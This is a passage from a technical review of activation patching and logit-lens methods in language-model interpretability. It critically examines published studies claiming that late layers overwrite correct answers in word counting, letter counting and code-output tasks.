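For the car-wash question, the second prompt needs to be one on which the model recommends driving. If the model recommends walking for both the car wash and the gift card, its scores on those two prompts are similar, so there is little difference to trace. One candidate adds a clause saying that the car has to be at the car wash. The original question then needs an irrelevant clause with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other. The prompt that gets the correct answer is the *clean* prompt, and the other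 is the *corrupted* one.

The procedure in Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every component of interest.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one. All later components then compute their outputs from the altered stream.

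The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Take the score of "drive" minus that of "walk", so that positive numbers favour the correct answer. (The distance sweeps used the opposite sign.) Suppose the clean prompt gives +3, the corrupted prompt −1, and the corrupted prompt with one patched head +1.8. The restoration is

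$$\frac{1.8 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2.8}{4} = 0.7$$

The head's clean output is enough to recover 70% of the difference between the prompts, and in this example it also changes the answer. Repeating the third run for each head gives a map of where the difference matters. The values need not add up to 1, because one head's effect may pass through another. They can be negative or greater than 1, and they become unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close.

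### Sufficiency and necessity

The patch just described, called *denoising*, tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits that neither result implies the other.

Suppose two heads each bring the requirement to the last position, and either one is enough to make a feed-forward layer favour "drive". Denoising either head restores "drive", but noising just one has no effect because the other still supplies the requirement, so a study that used only noising would miss both heads. Now suppose the feed-forward layer needs two separate inputs, one indicating that the errand is a car wash and the other that the trip starts from somewhere else. Noising either input stops the layer from favouring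 "drive", but denoising just one has no effect while the other is still corrupted, so a study that used only denoising would miss both inputs.

Denoising can also succeed by copying an answer that has already been computed, which does not show what caused it. Copying the entire residual stream at the last position after the last block gives a restoration of exactly 1 for any pair of prompts, because the logits depend on nothing else. Patching a single late head has a milder version of this problem, because the head's output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Researchers therefore patch across all layers and positions and look for the earliest places where a patch restores the answer. They can also use donor prompts that share the relevant fact but have a different answer.

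### Path patching and attribution patching

Ordinary patching lets the changed output reach every later component. Path patching restricts it to one. Since the stream is a sum, the input to a later component $v$ can be edited to include the changed output of an earlier component $u$ and nothing else:

$$h_v' = h_v(x) + a_u(x') - a_u(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ is the donor. If this edit changes the answer, $v$ responds directly to what $u$ writes. This is the most specific claim of the five methods. The test can distinguish a distance head that affects the answer only through a feed-forward layer from one that affects the answer directly, with the feed-forward layer amplifying or dampening the effect. These two arrangements look the same under ordinary patching.

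Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to compare how GPT-2 Medium does the IOI task and how it answers questions about the colour of an object in a list. For each task, they found the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that influence those, and so on. Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 were shared. The colour task made little use of a group of heads that, in IOI, stop the name movers from attending to the wrong name. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Predicting a successful repair supports their account of the connections much more strongly than fitting existing data alone would.

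The number of paths is a practical obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers, and *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections among its components. Even patching heads one at a time takes a lot of compute in large models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) puts a single sweep at more than 50 GPU-hours for models with at least 32 billion parameters, and patches groups of heads in those models instead.

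Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. In the notation of Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the estimate for the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

$$g(u \to v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and donor prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric, usually the logit difference, with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model.

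The estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly as $z_u$ changes to $z_u^*$. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token violates this assumption, because small changes to its input have almost no effect while a full replacement can redirect its attention. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each step by how far the activation moves in it, and finds circuits that are at least as stable across fresh samples of prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. For claims about a particular head, the safest approach is to shortlist components using such estimates and then patch them exactly.

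### Choices that change the result

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the donor changes the distance, the patch will highlight components that respond to distance, and a head that responds to the errand will look irrelevant. If the donor changes the errand, the reverse holds. Components that promote "walk" in both prompts won't appear, however much they contribute to the wrong answer.

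Patching results depend on which token is changed, even within one task. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of "John" in IOI prompts, patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mention and the other name instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

Early studies often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, which requires no second prompt. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in a similar word. This may be partly because noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. In normal IOI prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. With a word swap, the heads worked normally but on different names. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps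 wherever the prompts allow them.

The choice of metric can also change the conclusion. In the worked example, the restoration was 0.70 when measured by logit difference. If "walk" and "drive" are the only possible answers, the probability of "drive" is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.86 in the patched run, so the restoration measured by probability is 0.86. Measured by accuracy, it is 1, because the answer changed from wrong to right.

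Another drawback of probability for studying shortcuts is that it can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one IOI experiment, the correct name had a probability of 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching missed one of the two heads known to oppose the correct name when effects were measured by probability, but both were detectable in logit difference.

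The logit difference can also make a patch look partly successful when it has only damaged the model. In the worked example, a patch that leaves the model with no preference between the two answers moves the logit difference from −1 to 0. That counts as a restoration of 0.25, although the patch transferred no relevant information. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' scores separately.

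A patch can cover one token position or all of them. If a head helps the answer at one position and hurts it at another, summing its effects across positions can make it look unimportant. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on IOI with attribution patching. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. A study of the car-wash question should therefore patch the distance, the errand and the last position separately.

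The effect of patching several components together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL and found peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. A strong effect from a group of layers may reflect a computation they perform jointly, and it doesn't show that any one layer is responsible.

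### Control donors and random components

A patch that improves the answer could carry the relevant information, the answer itself, or nothing specific. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses controls that help separate these possibilities.

In Wessel's task, a model sees examples of a three-token pattern and has to complete a new one. The tokens are arbitrary words, and the third repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Yang and colleagues had previously identified three groups of heads. Abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, induction heads predict the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that prediction back into a token. Gemma 2-2B gets 17% of ABA prompts right with one example and 99% with ten. Wessel copied the heads' outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts.

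The main donor is *matched*, meaning its last example is the recipient's only example. The *shuffled-token* donor follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so an effect that also appears with this donor can't come from copying the answer token. In a third condition, Wessel patched the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 200 ABA prompts per condition.

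| Model | No patch | Induction heads, matched | Induction heads, shuffled | Retrieval heads, matched | All three groups, matched | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the shuffled donor worked as well as the matched one, so the induction heads appear to carry the rule independently of the tokens. In Gemma it achieved about two-thirds of the matched improvement, and in Qwen about half, so the heads in those models may also carry some token-specific content. Patching random heads in Llama raised accuracy by 7 points, so the effect specific to its induction heads is closer to 16 points than 23.

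The retrieval heads are harder to interpret because Wessel reports the shuffled donor only for induction heads. She argues that the patches don't merely inject the answer, since accuracy in Gemma stayed below the 99% the model achieves with ten examples, but a patch that injected the answer imperfectly could also fall short. Her experiment with no examples is more convincing. The prompt contains only the first two tokens of a pattern, and the answer depends on the donor. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads from an ABA donor gave the ABA answer 56% of the time, and patching them from an ABB donor gave the ABB answer 73% of the time.

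Wessel chose the heads with a permutation test. Each head has a patching score for every pair of prompts. The test randomly flips the signs of these scores 5,000 times and records the highest average among all heads each time. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of those maxima. This guards against picking a head whose average is high only by chance, which is a risk when comparing several hundred heads.

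Random heads are a weak control if they add very little to the residual stream, because replacing a small output has little effect regardless of its content. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* therefore also compares the heads it studies with others whose outputs are similar in size.

A similar donor for the car-wash question could use an errand with a different answer word, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired. If patching from a model's correct answer to that question raised "drive", the patched heads would carry something like the requirement that the vehicle be there, whereas if it raised "sail", they would carry the answer.

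### Patched states outside the normal range

Even when both prompts are ordinary text, patching activations from one into a run on the other creates a combination that may never occur on a real prompt. Later layers can respond to this combination in unusual ways, so a patch can produce the right answer through a mechanism the model does not use on real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, separates harmless departures from the normal range of activations and departures that activate hidden pathways.

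In an unmodified model, nobody knows which successful patches are of the second kind. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching them off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

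Measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones is not a reliable safeguard against successes that use a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these successes, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because they tended to lie closer to normal activations than legitimate successes did. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations using a third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, with a default threshold of 2. Liu and Chen found that this measure gave inconsistent results. The threshold looks too low, since the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of entries, and a normal 64-entry activation would score about 8.

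Liu and Chen's own test restricts every neuron in the later layers to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, which makes it unreliable in such cases.

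How often this happens without planted pathways is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. That intervention searches for a direction to swap while avoiding the directions that carry most of the normal signal. An optimised search can find routes the model never uses, so its successes need more checking than those of a plain patch from a matched prompt.

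### From one template to another

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it by replacing everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt. *Faithfulness* is then the restoration formula applied to the whole circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit only}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

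*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio language models, uses this ratio. Wu and colleagues also use it, with a difference in probabilities as the score. A value near 1 doesn't guarantee a complete circuit. If helpful components add 6 to the full model's score relative to the corrupted prompt and harmful ones subtract 3, a circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no harmful components has a faithfulness of exactly 1. In a study of shortcuts, the missing harmful components would be the ones of most interest.

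Comparing a circuit with random circuits shows whether its high score is meaningful. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for whether a noun refers to a living thing scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random sets of connections of the same size in four models. Three repetitions with different samples of prompts produced largely the same connections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, a simpler replacement preserve it, and the effect carry over to new examples.

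The IOI circuit shows why new examples need to include new templates. Wang and colleagues described it as an algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, so that both names occur twice. The algorithm should fail on this variant, DoubleIO, but GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above the other name with about 89% confidence.

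The circuit outperformed the model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against the model's 2.12. Nainani and colleagues measure faithfulness by dividing the circuit's score by the model's, which gives 1.29 here and 0.90 on the original template. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, faithfulness rose to 2.59.

The excess came from the test procedure. The original template repeats only "John", so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". Testing the circuit on DoubleIO therefore ablated the connections from the second "Mary". The heads could then detect only the repetition of "John", so the circuit suppressed "John", the wrong answer, every time. In the full model, some of these heads respond to both repetitions.

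Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit on DoubleIO and found all the original components, plus ten connections from the second "Mary". With these connections added, faithfulness was 0.77. The model therefore still used the original components on the new template, but the description of the algorithm no longer fit. The original circuit's good performance on DoubleIO was misleading, and only the comparison with the full model showed this.

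Wu and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They computed a circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits across templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They report that circuits also depend on the template in IOI, the task where Nainani and colleagues found complete reuse of components. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Nainani and colleagues began with a known circuit and extended one template, whereas Wu and colleagues ranked all connections for every prompt. Two circuits can also share their heads but differ in the connections between them.

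Averaging over many templates can hide such differences by merging several circuits into one. Wu and colleagues search each template separately, so they can measure how much the circuits overlap, but no study can cover every phrasing. Researchers could at least identify a circuit for the car-wash answer on some of Li and colleagues' six phrasings and test it on the others.

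## Layer-by-layer readouts of wrong counts and wrong code answers

Late overwriting is easiest to test on questions with one short, checkable answer, because researchers can apply the logit lens after every layer and see which answer ranks highest. The main published claims concern counts of repeated words, counts of letters and the return values of short programs. In all three tasks, a probe can decode the correct answer from the residual stream, but the last layers score a wrong one higher.

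Neither observation shows that the correct answer was ever in the lead, as late overwriting requires.

### Counting repeated words

Venkatesh gave five instruction-tuned models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked how many times the word appears. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. All five models split the list into ten tokens, so the errors don't come from the tokenizer merging words.

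He trained a probe at every layer to predict the count from the residual stream at the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the count that it predicts) was above 0.99 at every block. In Llama-3.2-3B, it started equally high and fell to 0.93 at the final layer.

With the logit lens, by contrast, the leading tokens in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B are not numbers until layer 13. At the input to layer 14, the leading number is 12. That layer's attention heads leave it at 12, but its feed-forward layer changes it to 8, which remains the leading number until the output. The wrong answer settles at 87.5% of the network's depth in this model, 92.8% in Llama-3.2-3B and 85.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh concludes that a feed-forward layer in this range overwrites a correctly encoded count.

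But on the ten-apple list, L14 replaces one wrong number, 12, with another. The lens shows 12 at the input to L14 for every tested list of seven to fifteen apples, so this number doesn't vary with the count. The correct token, "10", is among the top five from L14 to L16 but never ranks first.

The ablation results also count against the claim. Venkatesh set the output of the L14 feed-forward layer to zero and recorded the new answer. He did the same at L26 in Llama-3.2-3B, where he also ran a second test, replacing the L26 output with its average on lists of different words.

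| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, normal answer | Llama-3.2-1B, L14 set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, leading number before L26 | Llama-3.2-3B, L26 set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, L26 set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | not given | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | not given | 14 | 14 |

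Removing L14 never produces a correct count at any length. On the paper's main prompt, which has ten apples, the answer stays at 8, so the block isn't necessary for the wrong answer. With twelve apples, the leading number before L14 is correct, but removing L14 gives 16. With eight apples, the model's normal answer is correct, and removing L14 makes it wrong. Venkatesh reports only zeroing for this block, and replacing its output with an average might have given a clearer result.

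Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to real overwriting. On the ten-apple list, 14 ranks first after L22, 10 ranks first at L24 and L25, and the feed-forward layer at L26 returns 14 to first place. Replacing L26's output with the average makes the model's answers follow the length of the list much more closely, and three of the six are correct. L26 therefore does suppress information that could have improved the answer.

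Two details complicate this reading. Before L26, the leading number is 10 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples, so it may be correct for ten only by coincidence. And with ten apples, replacing L26's output with its average gives 11, not the 10 that was leading. This may be partly because the average comes from lists of different words, and the model answers 11 for a list of ten different words.

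The effect of L26 also depends on how the words are separated. With spaces, it adds 1.75 to the logit of the wrong answer relative to the correct one. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favours the correct answer by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model counts correctly. The wording of the question matters too. When Venkatesh asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", L26 still favoured the wrong answer by 1.06, but the model correctly answered 10. When he asked for a "tally", the lens showed 8 both before and after L26, and the model again answered 10, so a later layer had replaced the wrong number with the correct one.

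For Qwen2.5-1.5B the lens can't settle the matter. Its tokenizer splits "10" into two digits, so no single token represents the correct answer.

### Counts and list lengths

The probe results are the main evidence that the models had the correct count, but prompt length confounds them. Venkatesh trained each probe on 13 prompts, one for each count from three to fifteen apples. The prompts differ only in the number of apples, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer. A probe that responds to prompt length would therefore score as well as one that responds to the number of apples. He reports no control for length.

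The probe's score on the raw token vectors, before the first block, was −0.17. This is exactly the score of a probe that has no information. He tested each prompt with a probe trained on the other twelve, and the best guess without information is the average of those twelve counts. That guess misses by 13/12 of the prompt's distance from the overall average, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17$$

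The last token is the same in every prompt, so its starting vector can't carry the count. By the end of the first block, attention has added a signal that grows with the list's length. This signal could equally be a count of apples or the distance to the start of the list.

Another argument in the paper has the same weakness. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for lists of one repeated word, which the model miscounts, and 0.29 to 0.52 for lists of different words, which it counts correctly. Venkatesh infers that the model encodes the count more precisely where its answer is wrong. But lists of one repeated word differ only in length, while lists of different words also differ in content, so a probe should be able to read length more easily from the repeated words.

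Lists in which only some of the words match would separate the number of matching words from the list length. Given nine apples and one banana in the middle, Qwen2.5-3B answers 10, the length of the list. It can't be relying on length alone, because it answers 0 for a list of only bananas. Venkatesh varied the number of bananas from one to five but reports only the models' answers for these lists. A probe that predicted the number of apples at a fixed list length would be much better evidence that the models represent the count.

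### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about counting letters. They had models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly regardless of the word. Instruction-tuned versions were right around 40% of the time.

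Probes did far better, predicting the letter count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words that were not in the training data. Using new words prevents the probe from memorising counts, but word length could still be a confound. A word with three i's is usually longer than a word with one, and the dataset description doesn't mention matching for length.

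Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, and in Qwen2.5-3B it stayed below 80% there. Datta and colleagues interpret this as information lost between the word and the answer position, and they found no attention head that specialises in moving it in their patching experiments. This routing failure does not fit easily with the other part of their account, in which the last layers suppress a correct answer that has already reached the answer position.

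To measure suppression, they applied the logit lens before and after each attention and feed-forward step and computed

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

By this measure, the final feed-forward layer of Llama-3.2-3B suppresses about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability, and the attention heads in the same layer suppress about 0.2%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the figures are 8% for the final feed-forward layer, 9% for the final attention heads, and 4% for the feed-forward layer before them.

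"Suppression" is a strong word for a change in this gap, because the gap also widens when the wrong answer gains probability from unrelated tokens and the correct one loses none. Datta and colleagues ran this analysis only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the gap must be positive at the output. The gap is close to zero in early layers, where the lens usually assigns more probability to tokens that aren't numbers, so it has to widen somewhere even if the correct count was never more probable than the wrong one. They don't report a layer at which the correct count was more probable.

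Running the same readout on correct answers would help explain the errors. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answers "1", so its last layers may promote "1" regardless of the word. If so, they would help whenever the correct count is 1, and the model would fail on other counts because of this fixed bias, without having computed a correct answer first. This explanation fits the near-chance accuracy better than suppression does, because a model that regularly computed the right count should output it at least some of the time.

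Datta and colleagues report no ablation of the final feed-forward layer to support the claim. Their closest result to causal evidence comes from one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing its output with its output from a prompt with the correct answer weakened the model's preference for that answer (a restoration of about −10 to −15%). They call it a final-layer head, although its label puts it in layer 32 of a 36-layer model.

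### Wrong answers about short programs

The best evidence of late rewriting comes from code tasks. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for the single-digit results of short Python programs. The programs covered six types of task, including variable tracking, arithmetic, loops and function calls. Most of the detailed analysis is of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers.

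At every layer, they used a linear probe and a second readout they call context-stripped decoding. For the second, they copied the residual stream at the last position into another prompt that contains the question but not the code, then ran the model's remaining layers as usual. If the model outputs the correct digit, the copied state holds the answer in a form that the later layers can use without attending to the program again, which an ordinary probe can't show.

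The probe usually succeeded before the second readout. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the second readout succeeded 10.7 layers later on average, or 38% of the model's depth, and in some programs it never succeeded. When Chen and colleagues nested three function calls instead of using one, the share of answers in which neither the correct digit nor any clear rival became usable rose from 19.1% to 57.4%. These cases look like failures to turn information into an answer, which late overwriting can't explain.

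In other programs both readouts gave the correct digit at the same layer, but the model's final answer was wrong. Chen and colleagues call these answers *overprocessed*. One of their comparisons, across all six task types, includes 6,240 overprocessed answers and 9,805 in which the final answer was still correct. Increasing the number of arithmetic steps from two to four raised the share of overprocessed answers from 25.4% to 47.5%.

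The definition is lenient because, with ten digits and 28 layers, the two readouts can agree on the correct digit at one layer by luck. When Chen and colleagues required agreement at three layers in a row, 74.6% of the cases that met the original standard still qualified, so luck doesn't account for most of them.

The second readout has a less obvious problem. It subtracts the scores that the stripped prompt produces on its own, which removes a bias but can also change which digit ranks first, so the top digit may not be the one that led in the model's own scores. At the last layer no computation remains, so without the subtraction the copied state would give the model's own answer. With the subtraction, the last-layer readout picked the correct digit only 28.4% of the time among correct answers for which the two readouts never agreed.

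Chen and colleagues also intervened by taking the state from the first layer at which both readouts were correct and blending it into the residual stream two layers later, with a weight of 30%. This corrected 47.8% of the overprocessed answers, averaged over the six types of task, but only 77% of previously correct answers stayed correct under the same procedure. The procedure also uses knowledge of the right answer, because they selected each state for its ability to produce the correct digit. Adding more of such a state would favour the correct digit even if no later layer had erased that digit. A state from a layer that favours a wrong digit would have been a useful control.

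### Which component rewrites the code answers

Chen and colleagues applied the logit lens to 84 overprocessed answers to find where the wrong digit begins to outscore the correct one. They compared only the correct digit and the digit the model finally gave. In 82 answers, there was a layer after which the wrong digit scored higher through to the end, and in 65 of these that layer was among the last six. The comparison leaves out the other eight digits, so the correct digit may have scored higher than the wrong one without scoring highest overall.

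They then removed part of what the responsible layer writes. With $W_U$ as the unembedding and $\gamma$ as the scale of the final normalisation, the direction that separates the two digits is

$$d = \gamma \odot \big(W_U[\text{wrong}] - W_U[\text{correct}]\big)$$

Deleting the attention output's component along $d$ at the takeover layer corrected 13.4% of the 82 answers. Deleting the feed-forward output's component corrected 15.9%, and deleting a random direction corrected none. The method's comparison of contributions assigned all 32 takeovers at layers 22 and 23 to attention, but deleting the attention component there corrected only one answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that several late layers write the competing digit together. This is plausible, but they have not found a part whose removal reliably uncovers the correct answer.

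Chen and colleagues repeated the search for the takeover layer in 16 models. The leading answer changed in a late layer in every model, but the component responsible differed. Their table shows how often the method attributed the change to attention instead of a feed-forward layer. They count a model as reliable if the last-layer lens reproduces at least 90% of its answers.

| Model family | Share assigned to attention | Reliable models |
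|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 67% | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 51% | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3 base | 68% | 1 of 4 |
| Llama | 12.5% | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 1 of 1 |

No single type of layer accounts for overwritten answers, even within one model family. Venkatesh traced the miscount in Qwen2.5-1.5B to a late feed-forward layer, but most of the late rewrites in Qwen2.5 base models on code come from attention.

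Late feed-forward layers can also supply the correct answer. Chen and colleagues compared programs that use a loop with equivalent programs that write out every step, which are harder for the model. For programs that update two variables, they copied the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying the attention output of layer 26 or a feed-forward output from an unrelated program corrected none. In these cases the written-out version failed because its late layers added too little support for the correct digit. A lens readout might show the correct digit declining relative to other candidates in the same layers, even though nothing overwrote it.

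### Layers that routinely oppose each other

A late layer that works against an earlier one may be behaving normally. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would typically have a similarity within 0.016 of zero. The effect didn't appear between layers further apart, or in the other two families, GPT-2 and Phi.

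The opposition is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also showed that it depends directly on the earlier layer. The next layer's opposition grew stronger when they scaled up the earlier layer's contribution and weaker when they scaled it down.

The second layer doesn't shrink everything equally. Patrawala and colleagues approximated its response by a linear map and looked at directions in which the map only stretches or reverses its input. If the first layer writes $a$ along such a direction and the map multiplies it by $\lambda$, the stream is left with

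$$a + \lambda a = (1 + \lambda)\,a$$

Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly, which together account for at least 15% of the variance in its contribution. Many had a $\lambda$ close to −1, so the next layer cancelled them almost completely. Others had a $\lambda$ around 0.5, so the next layer strengthened them. They suggest that layers write several candidates and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but say they haven't tested this idea.

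In lens readouts, an answer that leads for a layer or two may therefore be a candidate that the model would discard anyway. Numbers are among the tokens with the most opposition between layers, so counting tasks could be especially prone to these brief leads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 leads the other numbers after L11, vanishes at L12, returns at L22, loses the lead to 10 at L24 and regains it at L26. But this effect can't fully explain the late miscounts, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and the miscounts settle in the last 15%.

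A late layer's role can also change with what the rest of the network is doing. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30. Every choice is valid, so there is no correct answer to override, but the experiment separates what an attention head writes from how later layers process it.

They first changed the model's choice from 17 to 15 by raising the activation of one neuron just before the answer. Both numbers start with 1, so the change shows up at the second digit, in the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5. They then partly reversed the change by replacing the output of attention head 26 in layer 33 in one run, and the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads together in another. Measured directly after the replacement, the two effects on this difference were almost equal, at 0.022 and 0.023 towards 7. At the model's output, the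 effect of head 26 had grown to 0.153, and that of the other heads only to 0.034.

The last two feed-forward layers (34 and 35) produced nearly all of this difference, which fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 when Huang and Liu held the outputs of both fixed. By their reconstruction from saved activations, fixing only layer 34's feed-forward output would have strengthened the effect of the other 31 heads from 0.034 to 0.062, and fixing only layer 35's would have weakened it to 0.010. The same feed-forward layer can therefore oppose one signal while amplifying another, so labelling it "suppressive" from a single prompt would be misleading.

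These numbers come from a prompt that Huang and Liu selected because the model was almost undecided between 17 and 15. The two answers differed by 0.39 in log-probability, compared with a median difference of 19.8 across the 18 prompts in the panel. Only one of twelve new wordings met the conditions for repeating the test, and the late feed-forward layers accounted for much of the difference between the heads in that case too.

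Late feed-forward layers also matter when a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 such choices and used activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts to rank its components. The attention heads of layer 24 ranked first, followed by feed-forward layers 35 and 31 and the attention heads of layer 21. Layer 35 is the last in the model, where a component that helps to express a choice would be expected to have a large effect. The effect is therefore not by itself a sign of interference.

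The same model makes an error that resembles answer override. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and in some prompts set a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 can meet such a deadline, but the model chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choices depended on the order of the options, which makes order the cue. The residual stream separates time horizons into ordered clusters, from seconds to centuries, so information about the deadline was probably available. The patching results don't explain why the order of the options outweighed the deadline.

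Decoding accuracy was also a poor guide to influence in this model. A probe for the preference between short and long term was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but adding a vector to push the model towards long-term answers worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well from layer 23 onwards.

### Telling override from ordinary correction

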